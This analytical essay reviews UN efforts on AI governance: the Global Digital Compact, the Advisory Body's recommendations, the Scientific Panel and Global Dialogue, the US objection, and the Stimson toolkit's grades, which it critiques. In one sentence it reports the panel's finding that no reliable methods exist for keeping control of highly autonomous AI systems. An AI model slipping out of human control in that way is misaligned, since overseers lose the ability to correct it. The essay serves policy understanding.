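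Ponzio and colleagues had warned against a later review, writing in June that progress would be "stunted" if governments waited until mid-2026 to take stock of the Pact. They also complained that diplomats were sticking to language from earlier agreements and conceding little to one another. In May, four months before the summit, one diplomat had already congratulated the Pact's negotiators for having "safely landed the plane".

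### *Governing AI for Humanity*

Days before the summit, the AI Advisory Body published its final report. Its members served in a personal capacity and consulted widely, with more than 500 experts joining 18 sessions on particular subjects. They described the report as a majority consensus, so individual members may disagree with parts of it. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* contains seven recommendations:

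- a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks;
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also share information about serious AI incidents;
- an exchange for AI standards, since standards bodies have no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety";
- a network of training centres that would also offer computing power and data;
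- a global fund for AI, taking money and contributions in kind;
- a framework for the data used to train AI, including common rules on where it comes from;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

The Compact includes the first two in outline and refers the fund to the Secretary-General for further work. Governments only urged the existing standards organisations to collaborate. They assigned data governance to a working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an existing UN body.

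The Advisory Body considered an international agency but wrote, "we are not recommending this action currently". It chose a light network instead, citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. It added that if the risks became more acute, this judgement could change and AI might need "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement.

Ponzio agreed with much of the diagnosis but still wanted an agency. In his October interview with Correio Sabiá, he quoted the Advisory Body's participation figures loosely, saying that 118 countries "are not participating in any international forum" and that seven countries dominate the seven forums.

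The Advisory Body's finding is narrower. It covers seven initiatives outside the UN, several of which were declarations or sets of principles rather than standing forums. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The Advisory Body deliberately excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all of which came from bodies open to almost every country. One of the initiatives it included was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Only those countries could have been party to all seven initiatives, so the number that were is weak evidence of who dominates.

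The figure of 118 is more significant because it is about three fifths of the UN's members. It supports Ponzio's complaint that most countries had no part in writing these early principles. That is an argument for a forum that every country can join, which the Global Dialogue could provide. But it doesn't settle whether the world also needs an agency that monitors companies, which depends on how dangerous AI is and whether governments can agree on rules.

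### How large a role for the UN

In February 2025 Spain and Costa Rica asked for outside views on the panel and the dialogue. Nabil (2025), in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, replied that the panel should inform governments and set out options without prescribing policy. He wanted the dialogue to be a place for exchanging ideas and thought it would be a mistake to aim for binding agreements. He argued that the UN cannot enforce AI rules and that attempting too much would damage its credibility. He still opposed a new AI agency but supported a small coordinating office much like the Advisory Body's.

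Nabil's advice also answers one American objection. US officials had feared that a panel would fail to agree on technical questions, but he suggested that it publish the disagreements instead of presenting only the majority view. That would be useful because experts differ so much on AI. He was less concerned than Ponzio about representation. He wanted experts from different regions but put merit ahead of regional balance. Even so, he accepted that smaller developing countries have too little say in existing discussions and thought a UN forum would help them.

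His point about enforcement is correct, but governments could agree to stronger powers by treaty, as they did for the IAEA. Such a treaty was far off in 2024, when the United States resisted even a panel with no binding authority.

Ponzio and his colleagues shared the worry about duplication. In June 2024, they warned that the panel and digital office in the draft Compact risked repeating the work of bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies with its own AI principles. They still wanted another body because nobody was coordinating the existing ones. The case for a new body is stronger if it can take over work from other institutions, but they did not name any that should give up work.

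Ponzio accepted in the interview that governments had not agreed on how to regulate AI and that discussions were at an early stage. He called the Compact "a first step", though "merely a non-binding principles pact", and said it was time to move to "serious governance structures". Nabil welcomed the Compact's modest aims as a sensible limit on what the UN should attempt.

UN history offers some support for Ponzio's hope. The General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and two binding human rights covenants followed in 1966. But the norms on state behaviour in cyberspace that a UN expert group recommended in 2015 are still voluntary. Even if AI follows the human rights example, binding agreements would not come until 2042, eighteen years after the Compact.

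## Putting the UN's AI panel and dialogue into practice

In August 2025, governments adopted a resolution without a vote that set out how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly appoints 40 experts to the panel for three years from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes one report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draw on existing research. The panel has no right to demand information from companies or to test their models.

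The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Any agreement will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

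Governments did not put the panel under an International AI Agency, as Ponzio had urged. They gave it a small secretariat, which the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. (A Stimson brief on AI governance from March 2025, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, is the work of Ponzio's colleagues.)

The resolution also keeps both bodies out of military AI, the danger Ponzio had put first in his 2024 interview.

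### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. When the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and 117 states voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

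The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In 2024, US officials had mainly argued that new bodies were premature and might duplicate existing ones. Better coordination could have addressed that complaint, but it cannot address the objection that AI is outside the UN's mandate.

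Few governments took the American side. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and other countries, including Canada, Israel and South Korea. Ukraine also supported the panel, but abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion. China wanted them to prioritize building poorer countries' abilities in AI.

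The Assembly could outvote the United States on the panel's membership, but it has no such power over American companies. The panel later cited estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Two American researchers, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, do sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

### The panel's first report

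The panel first met in March 2026 and elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before publishing its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

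The panel's main warning is that governments face an "evidence dilemma": they need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. It drew no confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across economies, how AI will affect jobs, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

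Three months is very fast by the IPCC's standards, but the panel may still struggle to keep up with AI. It cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the systems will be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long after a year, when the next annual report is due. The briefs on particular subjects could cover some developments between annual reports, and the panel plans one on whether AI governance measures work.

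The panel's lack of access to companies is a more lasting weakness. The panel's sources include Anthropic's technical report on its Mythos model and OpenAI's framework for managing risks. Both are useful, but the companies decided what to put in them. The agency Ponzio proposed would have monitored companies' safeguards independently, and nobody at the UN has that job.

### The first Global Dialogue

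The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the start of the first Global Dialogue. The UN had launched the Dialogue in New York the previous September, but counts Geneva as the inaugural session. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

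The attendance largely addresses Ponzio's complaint about the 118 countries that took part in none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. About 30 UN members did not attend. Even if all 30 were among the 118, some 88 of the excluded countries attended.

They did not agree to do anything in particular. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

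- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

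Delegations seem very unlikely to object to the first three, and even the fourth gives the UN no power over anyone. The UN describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap for the meetings. This would be a sequenced plan with clear priorities and a transparent, predictable process for governments and other participants. A sequence suits a short annual meeting because delegates in Geneva could identify disagreements and those at the next meeting in New York could try to settle them. The four areas of convergence are a weak start because they contain no disagreements to settle.

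The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. They will have the harder job of finding common understandings among governments, which the American objection to the whole process will make more difficult. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027.

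### How Stimson grades progress

The Pact for the Future has no system of its own for checking whether governments carry it out. Ponzio's team and the New School in New York built one, the Pact Monitoring Toolkit, which covered 24 of the Pact's 56 Actions in 2025 and 40 in 2026. The team divides each Action into its separate commitments and assigns one or more indicators to each. Every indicator has a target, a baseline from around September 2024 and the most recent figure available. The team compares the recent figure with the baseline and awards one of four grades.

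| Grade | Rule | Indicators in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive progress | At least 5 percent better than the baseline | 132 | 29% |
| Minimal progress | Some improvement, but less than 5 percent | 120 | 27% |
| No progress | No significant change | 136 | 30% |
| Regression | At least 5 percent worse | 64 | 14% |

Ponzio and colleagues correctly conclude that more than half of the 452 indicators showed some progress, but the grading scale favors this result. It counts a small improvement as "minimal" progress and an equally small decline as "no progress". Without the "minimal" grades, the share falls to 29 percent.

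The team also broke its own rules in some of its grades. It graded a rise in the share of women online from 65 to 71 percent as "minimal progress", but a rise from 68 to 74 percent for the whole population as "substantive progress". For its hunger indicator, the team set a benchmark of 100 points on the UN's food price index. The index moved further from that benchmark, from 124.6 to 125.3, but the team still recorded "minimal progress". Not all of these mistakes make the Pact look better, but they are a reason to treat the totals as approximate. The figures behind each grade are more reliable, and readers can check them.

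### The grades for AI

The panel and a UNESCO programme are graded under Action 30, in which governments promise that science and technology will contribute to human rights. The team monitors this action using eleven indicators.

One of them counts international organisations working on AI regulation and governance. Here the appointment of the Scientific Panel earned "minimal progress". The 5 percent rule can't be applied, because there was no earlier panel to compare it with, so the grade is a judgement. It seems fair, since the panel was new and had not yet reported when the team was writing. But the table lists the panel under "regulatory bodies", although it isn't even allowed to recommend a policy. The entry also credits the Secretary-General with appointing the members, when in fact the General Assembly did. This omits the vote in which the country with most of the world's AI computing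 power objected.

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology did better. Governments use it to examine how well prepared they are for AI, including their regulation, data infrastructure and skills. The number of countries using it rose by a third, from 60 in 2024 to 80 in 2026, which was comfortably enough for a rating of "substantive progress". An assessment can help a government that is about to write its first AI law or buy a system for its hospitals, but the count doesn't measure whether assessments led any government to change a law or any company to change a product.

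A UNESCO assessment that may have no effect on AI developers scores higher than the first global scientific panel on AI. Neither grade measures what has happened to the people whose rights Action 30 is meant to protect. A government could improve its record on everything Stimson counts by completing the assessment, sending a minister to Geneva and praising the panel's report, without asking anything of an AI company.

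The United Nations panel identified more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that they rarely include measurements of real-world effects. Some include no measurements, while others cover only inputs such as spending or training programmes. The panel warned that governance risks becoming symbolic as a result.

Ponzio and his co-authors acknowledge, when writing about peacekeeping, that counting mechanisms does not measure how effective they are. They add in their summary that the number of declarations and new processes will not determine success. They also had to work with a text whose promises are often too vague to measure. For AI, though, some better indicators are available. The team could count the governments that changed a rule after completing UNESCO's assessment, or the leading developers that let outside experts test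 a model before its release. Those numbers would be smaller and harder to collect, but they would better measure whether anyone is safer.

### What Ponzio's team wants next

The 2026 report lists Action 30, together with the panel and the Dialogue, among ten "flagship commitments" that Ponzio and his co-authors want governments to focus on before 2028. On AI, they ask for human rights impact assessments, a role for both bodies in the review of the Compact, and more engagement with companies. These requests are much more modest than creating an International AI Agency, and governments could meet most of them without a treaty.

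Governments have already granted part of the request about the review, since the common understandings from the New York Dialogue will feed into it. The panel has no equivalent role, although it could reasonably advise on what has changed since 2024. Contributing to the review would be awkward for either body, because the review may decide whether that body continues.

Impact assessments would come closest to affecting what developers do. A company would examine whether a system might, for example, harm people's privacy or discriminate against them, and ideally fix the problem before release. On 8 July, two days after the Dialogue opened, the UN human rights office and the business network BSR launched a project to build such checks into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). These checks are voluntary unless a national law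 requires them. The human rights office is also currently a weak partner. Ponzio and colleagues report that it received $191.5 million of an approved $246 million, and that its monitoring of abuses ran at half capacity through 2025.

The rest of the UN is short of money too. The organisation ran deficits of roughly 20 percent in 2024 and 2025, and its approved budget for 2026 abolishes 2,900 posts. American funding for the UN system fell from about $17 billion a year to $2 billion in 2025. Guterres has responded with a programme of cuts and mergers called UN80. In their 2025 report, Ponzio's team called many of UN80's measures overdue and argued that they could help the Pact by focusing the UN on its core strengths. But this argument could also be used against the AI bodies, since the United States made a similar one in February when it told the UN to return to its "core missions".

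The panel and the Dialogue are cheap by UN standards, but the Assembly gave them no new money. It told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, have supported the panel, and its secretariat says it could not have done its work without them. The panel could lose much of its support if one or two of these donors changed their priorities, even if none tried to influence its findings.

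Engaging companies may be the hardest request to meet, because they already have other forums. Ponzio and his co-authors call the series of AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India another "critical annual convening". In the summer of 2026, advanced economies also discussed child safety, incident sharing and supply chains in French-led talks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel considers all existing venues partial and ad hoc, and suggests a permanent UN platform where governments, scientists and leading developers could meet. A company might value a single forum that includes every government, especially if it sells worldwide. But it would have less reason to share anything sensitive at a two-day public meeting with thousands of attendees and a host whose authority its own government rejects.
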